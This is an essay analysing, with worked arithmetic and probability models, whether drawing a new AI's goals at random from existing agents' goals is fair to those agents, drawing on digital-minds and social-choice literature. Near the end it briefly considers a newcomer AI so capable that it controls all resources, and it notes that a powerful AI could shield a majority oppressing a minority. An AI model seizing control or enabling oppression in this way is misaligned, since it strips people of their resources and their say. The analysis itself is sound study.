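# Fairness to existing agents when a new AI's goals are drawn from theirs

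## The question and the distinctions it needs

The creator of an artificial agent with its own goals can pass on their own goals, look for goals that other people would accept, or leave the choice to chance, for instance by picking at random from the goals that existing agents hold. Random picking is attractive where people disagree, because the creator imposes nothing and each set of goals gets a chance in proportion to the number of agents who hold it. But the new agent also has a claim on resources and decisions that the existing agents used to divide among themselves, and choosing its goals fairly may not make up for that.

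In an invented example, ten agents each hold a tenth of a fixed stock of land. Seven of them (type A) want to keep as much land as possible wild, and three (type B) want to farm as much as possible. One of the ten is about to create an AI, and all eleven agents will then hold equal shares.

The ten existing agents are the incumbents, and the new AI is the newcomer. A value type is a group of agents who want the same things for the world, and the value distribution is the proportions of the types, here seven to three. An agent's or type's share of influence is the fraction of the resources or decision power it holds. When the newcomer arrives, each incumbent's share falls from a tenth to an eleventh, so each loses about nine per cent of what it had. This fall is called dilution, and it happens whatever the newcomer's goals are.

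The newcomer might hold its share only because it is able to take one, or because it is owed one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI with a capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good would be a person in the philosopher John Rawls's political sense, with a citizen's claims on the state, even if it felt nothing. They do not think that today's systems have these capacities. The arithmetic of the ten-agent case is the same whether or not the newcomer is owed a share, but the judgment of whether the outcome is fair may differ.

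The most direct way to set the newcomer's goals is to copy the creator's. If the creator is of type A, there will certainly be eight agents working for wild land and three for farms. A population draw instead picks one of the ten incumbents at random, with equal chances, and gives the newcomer that incumbent's goals. The newcomer then has a 70% chance of being an A and a 30% chance of being a B, so on average each type keeps its previous share of influence. This is the main reason for calling the draw fair.

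A source draw takes the new AI's goals from the process that gave the incumbents theirs, such as an upbringing, a culture or, if they are AIs, training. That process could have produced other goals. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that it produces an A six times in ten, a B three times in ten, and once in ten a C, who wants to cover the land with cities. Ten agents produced this way will include no C about 35 per cent of the time, so the absence of a C among the incumbents may be luck. A source draw can still produce a C, which a population draw can't do when no incumbent is one. But a source draw does not preserve the seven-to-three split, even on average, unless the wider distribution happens to have the same proportions. Which draw looks fairer depends on whether agents who exist have some standing that agents who only might have existed lack.

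The worry about copying the creator's goals is an old one in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks how to avoid a situation "in which some people simply impose their views on others". He proposes looking for fair processes for deciding which values to encode, rather than trying to identify the one true moral theory and build that in. A population draw could be such a process, but it would solve only part of the problem here. Gabriel's question of what an AI should be aligned with arises even for an AI that owns nothing, whereas the newcomer here arrives with an eleventh of the land.

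### Harm, wrong, procedure and result

People who call the population draw fair or unfair to incumbents may be judging different things: whether it makes incumbents worse off, whether it wrongs them, whether the procedure is fair, or whether the resulting division is fair. The draw can be fair in one of these senses and unfair in another.

Whether incumbents end up worse off depends on what they care about. An outcome-regarding preference is about how the world goes, whoever brings it about. If an A incumbent simply wants land to stay wild and the newcomer is also an A, the incumbent gains even though their own holding shrinks, because the wild share of the land rises from seven tenths to eight elevenths (73 per cent). A self-regarding preference is about what happens to oneself, and another agent of the same value type does not satisfy it. If an incumbent wants a large garden, or wants to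 be listened to personally, their share falls from a tenth to an eleventh whichever type the newcomer is. Most people presumably have preferences of both sorts, so it is hard to give a single yes or no answer to whether the incumbents are worse off.

Being worse off is also different from being wronged. A baker who loses customers to a better baker across the street is worse off, but most of us would say that nobody has wronged him. An official who throws away a ballot wrongs the voter even if that ballot would not have changed the result. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an adult human's, who has no say in the social and legal arrangements she lives under. This plausibly wrongs her even if the arrangements don't turn out badly for her, because agents with capacities like hers have a significant interest in having a say. One could reply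 that frustrating this interest is itself a kind of harm, and the distinction is less clear in such cases. Still, the other nine existing agents may have a complaint like Emma's if the creator adds an eleventh claimant without asking them, however the draw comes out.

The easiest way to separate procedure from result is to hold one of them fixed. Suppose the creator is an A. In one version, the creator copies their own goals into the newcomer. In another, the creator uses a population draw, which happens to select an A. Each incumbent has the same holding in both versions, and the same amount of land stays wild. So if a B incumbent has a complaint about the copying but not about the draw, the complaint must be about the procedure.

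A procedure can also be fair to some parties and not to others. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suppose that an arrangement protecting human privileges has an acceptable outcome, then ask whether it is still "procedurally objectionable" to engineer new minds' preferences so that they consent to it. They suggest considering how we would react to similar plans for human children, where teaching values is routine but genetically engineering them would be much more controversial. Their concern is for the mind whose preferences someone else is choosing. Giving each existing agent an equal chance doesn't address this concern, because the new mind gets no chance to choose under any of the methods.

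Suppose the draw lands on a B. Type B now holds four elevenths of the land, or 36 per cent, up from 30. Whether this result is unfair to the seven depends on how we count the newcomer. If it counts as an agent in its own right, four of the eleven agents hold four elevenths of the land, which is exactly proportional. If it counts as an extension of the B incumbents, three of the ten incumbents control more than a third of the land, and the seven have grounds for complaint. We can't tell from these figures which description is right, and I suspect no calculation could settle it.

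Theories of fair division offer more formal tests. One of them, population monotonicity, requires that no incumbent gains when a newcomer must be given a share of a fixed stock. The ten-agent case passes if we measure land held, since each incumbent's share falls from a tenth to an eleventh. It can fail if we measure how far incumbents get what they want, because an A incumbent with outcome-regarding preferences gains whenever the newcomer is an A. The veil of ignorance is a different kind of test, in which people imagine choosing without knowing which person they will turn out to be. Their choice depends heavily on whether they know they will be among the ten or must allow for being the eleventh.

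### Compared with what?

Whether the newcomer leaves an incumbent better or worse off depends on the baseline, which is the situation we compare the newcomer's arrival with. There are at least three possible baselines, and the population draw looks quite different against each.

If the baseline is no newcomer, every incumbent loses land, and those with self-regarding preferences are certain to be worse off. Incumbents with outcome-regarding preferences could gain or lose, depending on the draw. The fraction of land that serves their type rises if the newcomer shares their type and falls if it does not.

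If the baseline is instead a newcomer with the creator's goals, and the creator is again an A, dilution no longer affects the comparison, because each incumbent holds an eleventh in both situations. The only difference is how the newcomer's own eleventh is used. The B incumbents gain from the population draw because it gives them a three-in-ten chance at a share that would otherwise certainly have gone to wild land, and the A incumbents lose from the same change.

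The draw looks even better when the baseline is a newcomer whose goals are alien to everyone. That newcomer would use its eleventh of the land for something neither type wants. A population draw gives both types a chance at that land and takes nothing from either, so no incumbent has reason to prefer the baseline. The weight of this comparison depends on what AIs would be like if nobody chose their goals with care. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a common assumption that such AIs would have alien or "random" preferences, and traces it to the stereotype of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. "Random" there means arbitrary, whereas a population draw selects at random from goals that somebody already holds.

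The right baseline depends partly on the facts. If the creator could refrain from creating anything, the natural comparison seems to be with no newcomer. If somebody else will create an eleventh agent anyway, that comparison is irrelevant. But the facts are not enough to choose a baseline, because a creator who threatens to build an agent with alien goals can make almost any alternative look like a favour. An outcome that the creator had no right to bring about is a poor baseline for judging what the incumbents are owed.

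Shulman and Bostrom draw a related distinction between the prospect of creating new minds and the case in which those minds already exist. They note that a strict view that we have duties only to existing people would imply a duty not to create new minds if doing so would harm existing people. They add that most people would reject this view, since it also implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Once the new minds exist, the view no longer favours the people who were here before them.

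### Where the question comes up

The closest work concerns digital minds, or minds that run on computers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such minds could have strong moral claims to scarce resources, which could reduce what humans could defensibly claim for themselves even if no one violated anyone's rights. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) recommend creating minds whose preferences do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population. A population draw meets that recommendation only in part, because a B newcomer wants what three incumbents want and seven oppose.

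The same problem arises in voting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that giving each running AI one vote would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask how many votes an entity should have if it can split into duplicates and merge again, and doubt that there is a clear answer even to how many persons such an entity is. A copy is a newcomer whose goals are known in advance, because its creator chose which incumbent's goals it gets. Drawing each newcomer's goals at random from the population would remove much of the incentive to multiply, since the creator's goals would have no better odds than anyone else's.

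Writers have also discussed which AIs would make acceptable successors to humanity, including AIs that do not share their makers' goals. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes an earlier post on this subject by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Their discussion is mostly about whether the resulting future would be good, and less about what each existing agent loses in the process.

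Hardly anyone has written directly about a population draw. We therefore usually have to infer what a theory implies for the ten agents from what its defenders say about copies, children or voters, and the inference can fail where those cases differ from a population draw.

### What the argument assumes

The claim that a population draw is fair on average assumes that the newcomer gets an equal share. In *Ideas wanted*, a forum thread on democracy among human minds copied into software, one commenter proposed instead that anyone who makes a copy should divide their existing vote with it. In the ten-agent case, the creator and the newcomer would have a twentieth each, and the other nine incumbents would lose nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give a different reason to doubt the assumption, which is that artificial persons might need such different things from society that treating them on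 the same terms as humans would be hard to justify.

The argument also assumes that preferences are linear in share, so that each additional per cent of the stock is worth the same to an agent. Otherwise a type can keep its average share and still be worse off on average. Another commenter in the same thread imagined making a hundred clones and worried that a hundredth of a guaranteed minimum income might be too little to survive on. Near such a threshold, a small loss matters enormously. Shulman and Bostrom suggest nearly the opposite for very large stocks. They guess that humans might find a future in which they get 0.01 per cent of all resources at least 90 per cent as desirable as one in which they get everything, because digital minds would make the total so vast. With linear preferences, it would be only 0.01 per cent as desirable. Their guess also drops the assumption of a fixed stock,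 since the newcomers in their example produce most of what there is to divide.

Another assumption is that incumbents' preferences are outcome-regarding. An incumbent who cares only about their own holding does not care whether their type has kept its share.

The draw must also be faithful, meaning that the newcomer ends up with the goals the draw selected. If the draw selects a B incumbent but the newcomer wants orchards, when every B incumbent wants wheat, type B gains less than a full ally, while the dilution is the same as before.

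Finally, when there is more than one newcomer, the creator must make a separate, independent draw for each. Suppose the creator instead makes a single draw and builds a thousand newcomers with the goals it selects. Type A's average share is still 70 per cent, but A will hold either 99.7 per cent of the land or 0.7 per cent, depending on that one draw.

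## What a random draw does to each incumbent's influence

Suppose n incumbents have equal holdings and a fraction p of them are type A, so that there are np As. A newcomer arrives, and all n + 1 agents then hold equal shares. If the newcomer is an A, type A's share of influence becomes (np + 1)/(n + 1). If the newcomer is a B, it becomes np/(n + 1). A population draw gives an A with probability p and a B with probability 1 − p, so type A's expected share is

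p × (np + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − p) × np/(n + 1) = (np + p)/(n + 1) = p

The last step works because np + p = p(n + 1). Type A's average share is therefore the same as before, however many incumbents there are and however they are split among types.

In the ten-agent case, type A ends with 8/11 of the land (72.7 per cent) if the draw picks an A, and with 7/11 (63.6 per cent) if it picks a B. Its average share is 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7. Relative to that 70 per cent, type A has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 2.7 percentage points and a 30 per cent chance of losing 6.4.

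The same result follows without algebra. Each incumbent gives up 1/10 − 1/11 = 1/110 of the land, and these ten contributions make up the newcomer's 1/11. In return, each incumbent gets a one in ten chance that the newcomer will use that 1/11 as the incumbent would have. On average, this chance is worth 1/10 × 1/11 = 1/110 of the land, the same amount the incumbent gave up.

The result fails when agents' chances of setting the newcomer's goals don't match the shares of influence they give up. Suppose an A creator gives the newcomer half of its own tenth, much as Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might share their votes with the copies, and a population draw then sets the newcomer's goals. Type A's expected share falls from 0.7 to 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.685. Copying the creator's goals would have kept it at 0.7, so copying is the neutral method when only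 the creator gives up influence.

Unequal holdings cause a similar mismatch. If the seven As held only 35 per cent of the land between them, and every incumbent gave up the same fraction of its holding, a population draw would raise type A's expected share to about 38 per cent. The As would supply about a third of the newcomer's land but have a seven in ten chance of it sharing their goals. The creator would have to weight the draw by holdings to keep each type's expected share unchanged.

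### Compared with a creator who copies its own goals

If the newcomer is an A with probability q, type A's expected share changes by (q − p)/(n + 1). This is zero only when q = p, which is the probability the population draw uses.

A type-B creator who copies its own goals sets q to zero. Type A's share is then certain to fall from 70 to 63.6 per cent (7/11), while type B's rises from 30 to 36.4 per cent. For the As, this is the worst result the draw could have given them, without the 70 per cent chance of the better one. A type-A creator who copies its own goals raises type A's share to 72.7 per cent (8/11) for certain. If each incumbent were equally likely to become the creator, copying would give the same odds in advance as a population draw, but the means to build an AI are presumably not distributed at random.

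Copying is tempting even for a creator that cares a lot about its own land. A B creator loses 1/110 of the land from its own holding and gains 7/110 for its type. If it values both in proportion to the land involved, it gains overall as long as it puts less than seven eighths of the weight on its own holding. For an A creator, whose type gains only 3/110, the limit is three quarters.

The temptation also extends to making more than one copy. Five copies of a B would give type B eight agents out of fifteen and more than half of the land. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop political contests from being decided by who can afford the most "voting-clones". In their later propositions, they conclude that once people can create many minds loyal to a chosen cause, a democracy must either change its rule of one vote per person or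 regulate who creates such minds.

A rule requiring population draws would be fairly mild, since people could still create agents. But it would not protect anyone from dilution.

### An incumbent's own holding

An incumbent that cares only about its own share of influence gains nothing from the lottery, because that share falls to 1/11 whatever the newcomer's goals are.

The newcomer could still make up for this by adding to the stock of land. If the stock grows by a fraction g, each of the n incumbents ends up with (1 + g)/(n + 1) of the original amount, which is at least the 1/n it started with when g is at least 1/n. With ten incumbents the stock must grow by at least 10 per cent, and with a thousand by at least 0.1 per cent. In both cases the minimum growth equals one incumbent's original holding, which is also the amount the newcomer then receives.

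With m newcomers, the stock has to grow by m/n, so doubling the population requires doubling the stock. Shulman and Bostrom write that if growth doesn't keep up, and fast-multiplying digital minds have as strong a claim to a basic income as humans, an equal stipend would have to fall below what a human can live on, towards what a digital mind can live on. But in their example where humans keep only 0.01 per cent of the total, the humans have as much as before once the stock is ten thousand times its original size.

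Dilution could still matter with so much wealth, because some people may always want more for themselves. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, notes that billionaires give barely a larger fraction of their wealth to charity than the middle class does, and that people could have self-interested preferences that are nearly linear in resources, such as wanting to collect galaxies like stamps. People with such preferences would be better off after enough growth, but they would still resent each newcomer who took more than it added.

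Growth also doesn't help with things whose total is fixed, such as decision power, which always adds up to 100 per cent. An incumbent who values having a tenth of the say has only an eleventh after the newcomer arrives, however rich everyone has become.

A population draw can be made to work for self-regarding preferences, but this requires the newcomer to serve the drawn incumbent rather than itself. Suppose the draw picks an incumbent who wants a large garden. The newcomer might want a large garden for itself, which makes it a rival, or it might want *that incumbent* to have one and devote its own eleventh of the land to this. If it always does the latter, each incumbent has one chance in ten of controlling 2/11 of the land and nine chances in ten of controlling 1/11. The average is 1.1/11, or exactly a tenth, so the draw preserves each incumbent's average holding as well as the shares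 of types.

Bostrom and Shulman touch on the difference when they observe that copying an AI with "non-indexical" goals, which make no reference to whoever holds them, gives a population of identically motivated agents. Wanting a garden of one's own is an indexical goal, so a literal copy of that wish produces a competitor. The repair avoids this by making the newcomer something like one incumbent's servant, but then it is hard to see the newcomer as an eleventh claimant.

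### Mixed preferences

Suppose an A gives half the weight to the land it holds and half to the land its type holds, measured in the same units. Before the newcomer arrives, its score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4. After a population draw, its average score is 0.5 × 1/11 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.3955. The stock has to grow by about 1.15 per cent to bring the score back to 0.4, far less than the 10 per cent needed for an incumbent that cares only about its own land.

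This incumbent, an A, also has a good chance of gaining with no growth. The score rises to 0.409 if the newcomer is an A, which happens seven times in ten, and falls to 0.364 if the newcomer is a B. On average, the incumbent is slightly worse off.

A B incumbent with the same preferences starts from 0.2 and needs growth of 2.3 per cent. It loses the same amount of its own land, but that is a larger share of what it started with because its type holds less.

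These break-even figures depend on what "half the weight" means. In the calculation above, type A's seven tenths count for much more than the incumbent's single tenth, so the weighting is quite unselfish. If the incumbent instead cares equally about proportional changes in its own holding and its type's land, so that losing a tenth of one is as bad as losing a tenth of the other, the required growth is about 4.8 per cent for both As and Bs. I don't think either measure is obviously correct, and the gap between 1.15 and 4.8 per cent is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

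Everyone may value some of the same things. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls these consensus goods and distinguishes them from idiosyncratic goods, which only one party values. In its example, each person values a consensus good a thousandth as much as their idiosyncratic one. But if they all agree to spend everything on the consensus good, each gets a million times as much of it and ends up a thousand times better off.

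Dilution would matter much less to the ten incumbents if all eleven agents agreed to spend their holdings on flood defences that everyone wants. The total spent would be the same as when there were ten, so each incumbent would give up some control without losing any of the defences. This depends on the newcomer joining the agreement. Because its goals are drawn from the incumbents', it has much the same reason to join as they do, whereas an agent with very different goals might have none.

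### The cost of the gamble

An incumbent who cares only about outcomes may still dislike the draw, because it replaces a guaranteed 70 per cent with a gamble. This happens when each additional piece of land is worth less to the incumbent than the one before, so losing some land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps.

Suppose, for example, that an A's utility is the square root of its type's share. Before the draw, its utility is √0.7 = 0.8367. Afterwards, its average utility is 0.7 × √(8/11) + 0.3 × √(7/11) = 0.8363, slightly lower even though its type's average share is unchanged. The A would be just as happy with a guaranteed share of 69.94 per cent, so the draw is equivalent to losing about 0.06 of a percentage point. For a B with the same kind of utility, the draw is as good as a guaranteed 29.86 per cent, which is a larger loss from a smaller starting share.

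Other utility curves give larger losses from the gamble. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on competition over resources, argues that a logarithmic scale often suits large quantities better than a linear one. On that scale, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Logarithmic utility roughly doubles the loss in the ten-agent case, but the loss remains small next to the effect of dilution on a self-regarding incumbent. The table shows how much the stock would have to grow for each kind of incumbent to be as well off, on average, as before the draw.

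| What the incumbent cares about | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Its type's land, linear | 0% | 0% |
| Its type's land, square root | 0.09% | 0.46% |
| Its type's land, logarithm | 0.18% | 0.90% |
| Half its own land, half its type's, linear | 1.15% | 2.33% |
| Only its own land | 10% | 10% |

For a single newcomer, the main question is how much incumbents care about their own holdings, and their attitude to risk barely matters. This changes when newcomers keep arriving.

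### One newcomer after another

Suppose new agents keep being created, with a separate draw each time. It then matters whether each newcomer's goals are drawn from the original ten agents or from all the agents that exist at that moment, including earlier newcomers.

Drawing from the current population gives a process called Pólya's urn, which mathematicians have studied for about a century. An urn starts with seven red balls, representing the As, and three white balls, representing the Bs. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each added ball represents a newcomer. Pólya introduced the model to describe, among other things, the spread of infectious disease, according to the standard survey, Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007).

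Laulin's *A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes* (2020) shows that, given the draws so far, a type's expected share after the next draw equals its current share. A process with this property is called a martingale. Calculated before any draws, type A's expected share after a thousand newcomers is therefore still 70 per cent, just as it is after one.

An incumbent's actual share settles in the long run, but on a value that is itself random. Pemantle calls this the remarkable property of Pólya's urn and says that people outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation of it.

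This happens because each newcomer makes later draws of its own type more likely. If the first newcomer is a B, the chance that the second is an A drops from 70 to 64 per cent. The probability that the first five newcomers are all Bs is 3/10 × 4/11 × 5/12 × 6/13 × 7/14, or about 1 per cent. If every draw were made from the original ten, it would be 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24 per cent. Each newcomer changes the proportions less than the one before because the population is larger, so each type's share gradually settles, but it has no tendency to return to its starting value.

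Pemantle also gives the distribution of the final value, a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls, here seven and three. Its variance is p(1 − p)/(n + 1), or 0.21/11, so the standard deviation is 13.8 percentage points. Type A's final share lies between 60 and 80 per cent only about half the time. The Bs, who began with three agents in ten, have a 9 per cent chance of ending up with more than half of the land, and the As have a 5 per cent chance of ending up with more than nine tenths.

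Now suppose every newcomer's goals come from the original ten. The draws no longer affect one another, and after m of them the variance of type A's share is mp(1 − p)/(n + m)². The variance is largest when there are as many newcomers as incumbents, then shrinks towards zero as more newcomers arrive. The next table compares the standard deviation of type A's share under the two rules, in percentage points. The expected share is 70 per cent throughout.

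| Number of newcomers | Drawn from current population | Drawn from original ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| 90 | 13.1 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 13.7 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 13.8 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the earliest newcomers matter most. The first ten account for half of the long-run variance, which is roughly what economists mean by "lock-in". Risk aversion also matters more in the long run than for a single draw. A B incumbent with square-root utility would accept a guaranteed 28.3 per cent instead of the long-run gamble, giving up 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for a single draw.

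The drift is mostly a problem for small populations. With a thousand incumbents split seven to three, the long-run standard deviation of each view's share is only about 1.4 percentage points, and with a million it is negligible. But if only one incumbent holds a view, its share can easily halve or double by luck, however large the population is.

Neither rule limits dilution. The ten original incumbents started with all the land. After 90 newcomers, each incumbent holds 1 per cent, and after 990, each holds 0.1 per cent, which leaves the ten with 1 per cent between them. Type A's expected share is still 70 per cent, so a comparison of types alone would show no change on average.

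### When newcomers replace earlier agents

So far we have assumed that every agent stays in the population once it arrives, which may be wrong for AIs. Shulman and Bostrom think that economic pressure could lead to "obsolete" digital minds being erased very frequently, with newer ones taking over their hardware.

Suppose each newcomer gets the goals of a randomly chosen current agent, and a randomly chosen agent leaves. The population stays at ten, and type A's expected share stays at 70%. But eventually all ten agents are of the same type, and after that no draw can bring the other type back. The expected share is still 70% only because there is a 70% chance that everyone ends up type A and a 30% chance that everyone ends up type B.

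A similar result is known from machine learning research on models trained on the output of earlier models. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) analyses a simple case with one number to estimate, the mean of a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. Each round draws a sample using the current estimate and re-estimates the mean from that sample. The expected value of the estimate stays the same from round to round, but the estimate itself eventually falls to zero with certainty and stays there. Larger samples delay the collapse in proportion to their size but don't prevent it.

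Such collapse depends on the process drawing only on its own output. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, finds that recursive training behaves differently in the long run if an outside source, "howsoever minor", also contributes samples. For the ten agents, a permanent record of the original incumbents' goals could be that source. A type that had died out could return whenever a draw used the record.

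### Which agents belong on the list

Drawing from the original ten seems to protect incumbents better, since the proportions return to seven to three in the long run, but it gives newcomers land without any chance of passing on their goals. Suppose the first newcomer is an A, which raises type A's share to 8/11. If later draws use the current population, type A's expected share stays at 8/11. If they use the original list, it falls back towards 7/10, so the first newcomer has no effect on the proportions in the long run.

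Leaving newcomers off the list is hard to justify if they have the same standing as everybody else. Bostrom and Shulman ask us to consider a principle under which two beings that differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status. They allow for practical exceptions. For instance, copies made through illegal mass-replication might face limits on their political power, to reduce the incentive to make them. Population draws already remove most of that incentive, so the exception gives little support for leaving newcomers off.

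One compromise is to use the original list for some fraction of the draws and the current population for the rest. Any fixed fraction above zero eventually brings the shares back to seven to three, but a small fraction takes so long that it does very little for incumbents in practice. If one draw in ten uses the original list, the population has to grow about a thousandfold before the expected gap between the current split and the original one halves. If half of the draws use it, the population only has to grow fourfold.

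Correcting the balance by adding a few agents of the other type whenever the draw favours one would push the population towards an even split. Pemantle describes a variant of the urn, due to Bernard Friedman, in which each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the opposite colour. Even if each draw adds 1,000 of the colour drawn and only 1 of the other, the proportions end up at half and half, wherever they began. The Bs would gain a lot from such a correction, and the As could fairly object that it had nothing to do with the original seven-to-three split.

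A creator who plans ten newcomers can avoid luck altogether by giving each incumbent's goals to a different newcomer, which would make fourteen As and six Bs. If more agents are needed later, the creator could copy the goals of all twenty in the same way, and the split would still be seven to three. A lottery is needed only when there are too few newcomers to copy every existing agent's goals.

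## How the makeup of the population changes the verdict

A population draw keeps each type's average share of influence the same, whatever the starting mixture of types. But a group with an average share of 70 per cent risks less if its land may grow or shrink a little than if it may win or lose control of everything.

### When the incumbents agree

Suppose all ten incumbents are As and care only about how much land stays wild. The draw must pick an A, so the newcomer is everyone's ally. All of the land stays wild, as before, so dilution harms nobody. Nobody gains from the extra ally either, unless it brings new land, because there are no farms for it to replace. An extra ally helps a small group more than a large one. When the draw picks a type that makes up a fraction p of n incumbents, that type's share rises by (1 − p)/(n + 1). With ten incumbents, the rise is 6.4 percentage points for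 three Bs, 2.7 for seven As and zero for ten As.

Shared goals help no one when they are self-regarding. If each of the ten wants a plot on the riverbank for its own use, a newcomer with the same wish is another rival. The ten might prefer a newcomer whose goals are alien to all of them, if it were happy to take its one-eleventh share of the land in the desert. Outcome-regarding incumbents have no such reason to prefer an alien newcomer.

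### When every incumbent wants something different

If each of the ten incumbents is of a different type, the draw raises one type's share of the land from 1/10 to 2/11 and lowers the other nine types' shares to 1/11 each. Each type's expected share before the draw is still 1/10, but nine of the ten incumbents will end up with less land, both for themselves and for their type.

An incumbent with outcome-regarding preferences is then in almost the same position as a self-regarding one, except that it has a one-in-ten chance of a large gain. Its attitude to risk also matters more than in a population of two types. The stock of land would have to grow by 1.4 per cent to compensate an incumbent with square-root utility for the gamble, and by 2.6 per cent for one with logarithmic utility, each about three times what a B needed in the seven-to-three population. In a population of a thousand, each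 with its own type, 999 incumbents lose, but each loses only about a thousandth of what it had.

How fragmented a population looks depends partly on how finely we sort it. If ten incumbents all want wild land, but each wants it for a different animal, such as wolves or bears, they count as one type under a coarse sorting and ten under a fine one. A more informative measure is how much each incumbent values the others' projects. Suppose every incumbent counts land kept wild for another animal as 80 per cent as good as land kept for its favourite. Each incumbent then starts with a score of 0.82 (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), which rises to 0.836 if the draw picks it and falls to 0.818 if the draw picks somebody else. The loss in the second case, which is the likely one, is about a fifth of what it would be if each incumbent cared only about its own animal.

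### When a majority decides

So far, an agent with a tenth of the land has decided what happens on that tenth. But if agents vote, a group with 51 per cent of the votes can get its way on everything, so one extra voter may change nothing or a great deal.

Suppose there are eleven incumbents with one vote each, nine As and two Bs. After a population draw adds a newcomer, the As lead by ten to two or nine to three, and they win every vote either way. If the incumbents are instead six As and five Bs, the newcomer is a B with probability 5/11, which produces a tie. If a coin settles ties, the As' chance of control falls from 1 to 6/11 + ½ × 5/11, or about 0.77, even though their average share of the votes is still 55 per cent. This happens because a sixth B vote halves the As' chance of control, and a seventh A vote can't make up for that when six already gave them a majority.

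A larger population doesn't help. If one side leads by a single vote among a million and one voters, a newcomer barely changes anybody's share, but the majority's chance of control still falls to about three quarters. The rule for ties matters more. If a tie leaves existing policy in place and the As wrote that policy, an unlucky draw stops them from changing it but doesn't give the Bs anything.

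Other voting thresholds make other population splits sensitive to the addition of one agent. In the original ten-agent case, the As' majority of seven to three is safe under simple majority rule, since they still lead by seven to four after the worst draw. But if important decisions require two thirds of the votes, the As lose the power to pass them alone when their share falls from seven out of ten to seven out of eleven. They have a 30 per cent chance of losing that power and no chance of gaining anything in return.

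The Bs may reasonably see this differently. When they were outnumbered six to five, they had 45 per cent of the votes but no control under majority rule, and the draw gives them a 23 per cent chance of control. If control should be roughly proportional to numbers, the draw corrects an unfairness in majority rule, although it does not help the Bs when they are outnumbered nine to two.

How much the makeup of the population matters depends on what a majority can do. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg discusses AIs that obey majority preferences. He notes that in ordinary politics nobody can suddenly start oppressing a 49 per cent minority without harm or risk to themselves, so a narrow majority that barely cares about persecution won't vote for a policy that leads to civil war. A sufficiently powerful AI could protect the majority from those consequences,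 and a margin of one vote would then matter far more.

### Drawing from the source

A source draw does change average shares. Suppose the process that produced the incumbents produces As and Bs equally often. Ten incumbents will split seven to three or more unevenly, in favour of either type, about a third of the time, so a population with seven As is not unusual. After one source draw, the As' expected share falls from 70 per cent to (7 + 0.5)/11, or 68 per cent. After ninety, it falls to 52 per cent.

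In the earlier example, the source produces six As, three Bs and one C in ten. The Bs keep exactly 30 per cent on average, because they are as common among the incumbents as in the source. The As fall from 70 to 69.1 per cent, and the C type, which no incumbent held, gets the remaining 0.9 per cent. In general, a type loses on average if it is more common among the incumbents than in the source.

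One could argue that the As have no grounds for complaint because their majority was luck. With an even source, the process could just as easily have produced seven Bs, and nobody has a right to like-minded neighbours. On this view, luck in earlier draws doesn't entitle the As to object to a fair draw now.

But the As also supply most of the land at stake in the second throw. The seven As together contribute 7/110 of the land to the newcomer's eleventh, and the Bs contribute 3/110. With an even source, the newcomer is equally likely to be an A or a B, so each type gets back 5/110 on average. The As could complain that they supply 70 per cent of the newcomer's land but have only a 50 per cent chance of seeing it used their way, even if it was luck that made seven of the incumbents As. This complaint seems fair if the newcomer takes its share from the incumbents, and much weaker if it brings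 its own land.

Deciding what counts as the source is also a practical problem. When the existing agents are AIs from a single training process, the creator could perhaps run the process again. For humans, the source could be their parents, their culture or the whole range of possible human minds, and a creator free to choose among these could choose whichever favoured its own type. The creator would have less freedom to do this if it had to draw the new AI's goals from a list of existing agents.

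### When the newcomer controls everything

The newcomer might be so capable that it ends up with all of the land rather than an eleventh. The As' average share is still 70 per cent, since they have seven chances in ten of getting everything. But the standard deviation of their share rises from 4.2 percentage points when the newcomer holds an eleventh of the land to 23 when it holds half and 46 when it holds all. If it holds all of the land, self-regarding incumbents end up with nothing whichever goals the draw selects.

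A population draw for total control is a random dictatorship, a rule that economists have studied for about fifty years. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) defines the uniform version as choosing one agent at random, with equal chances, and carrying out that agent's favourite alternative. *Lottery Voting* (2010), a post on a blog about choosing by lot, describes the same idea as an election in which everyone votes as usual and one randomly chosen ballot decides the result.

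The central theorem comes from Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever benefit from misreporting their preferences, and ex post efficient if it never selects an outcome when another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) restates the theorem as saying that random dictatorships are the only rules that meet both conditions, even among rules that use chance. Random dictatorships are strategyproof because your ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then you get the outcome you ranked first.

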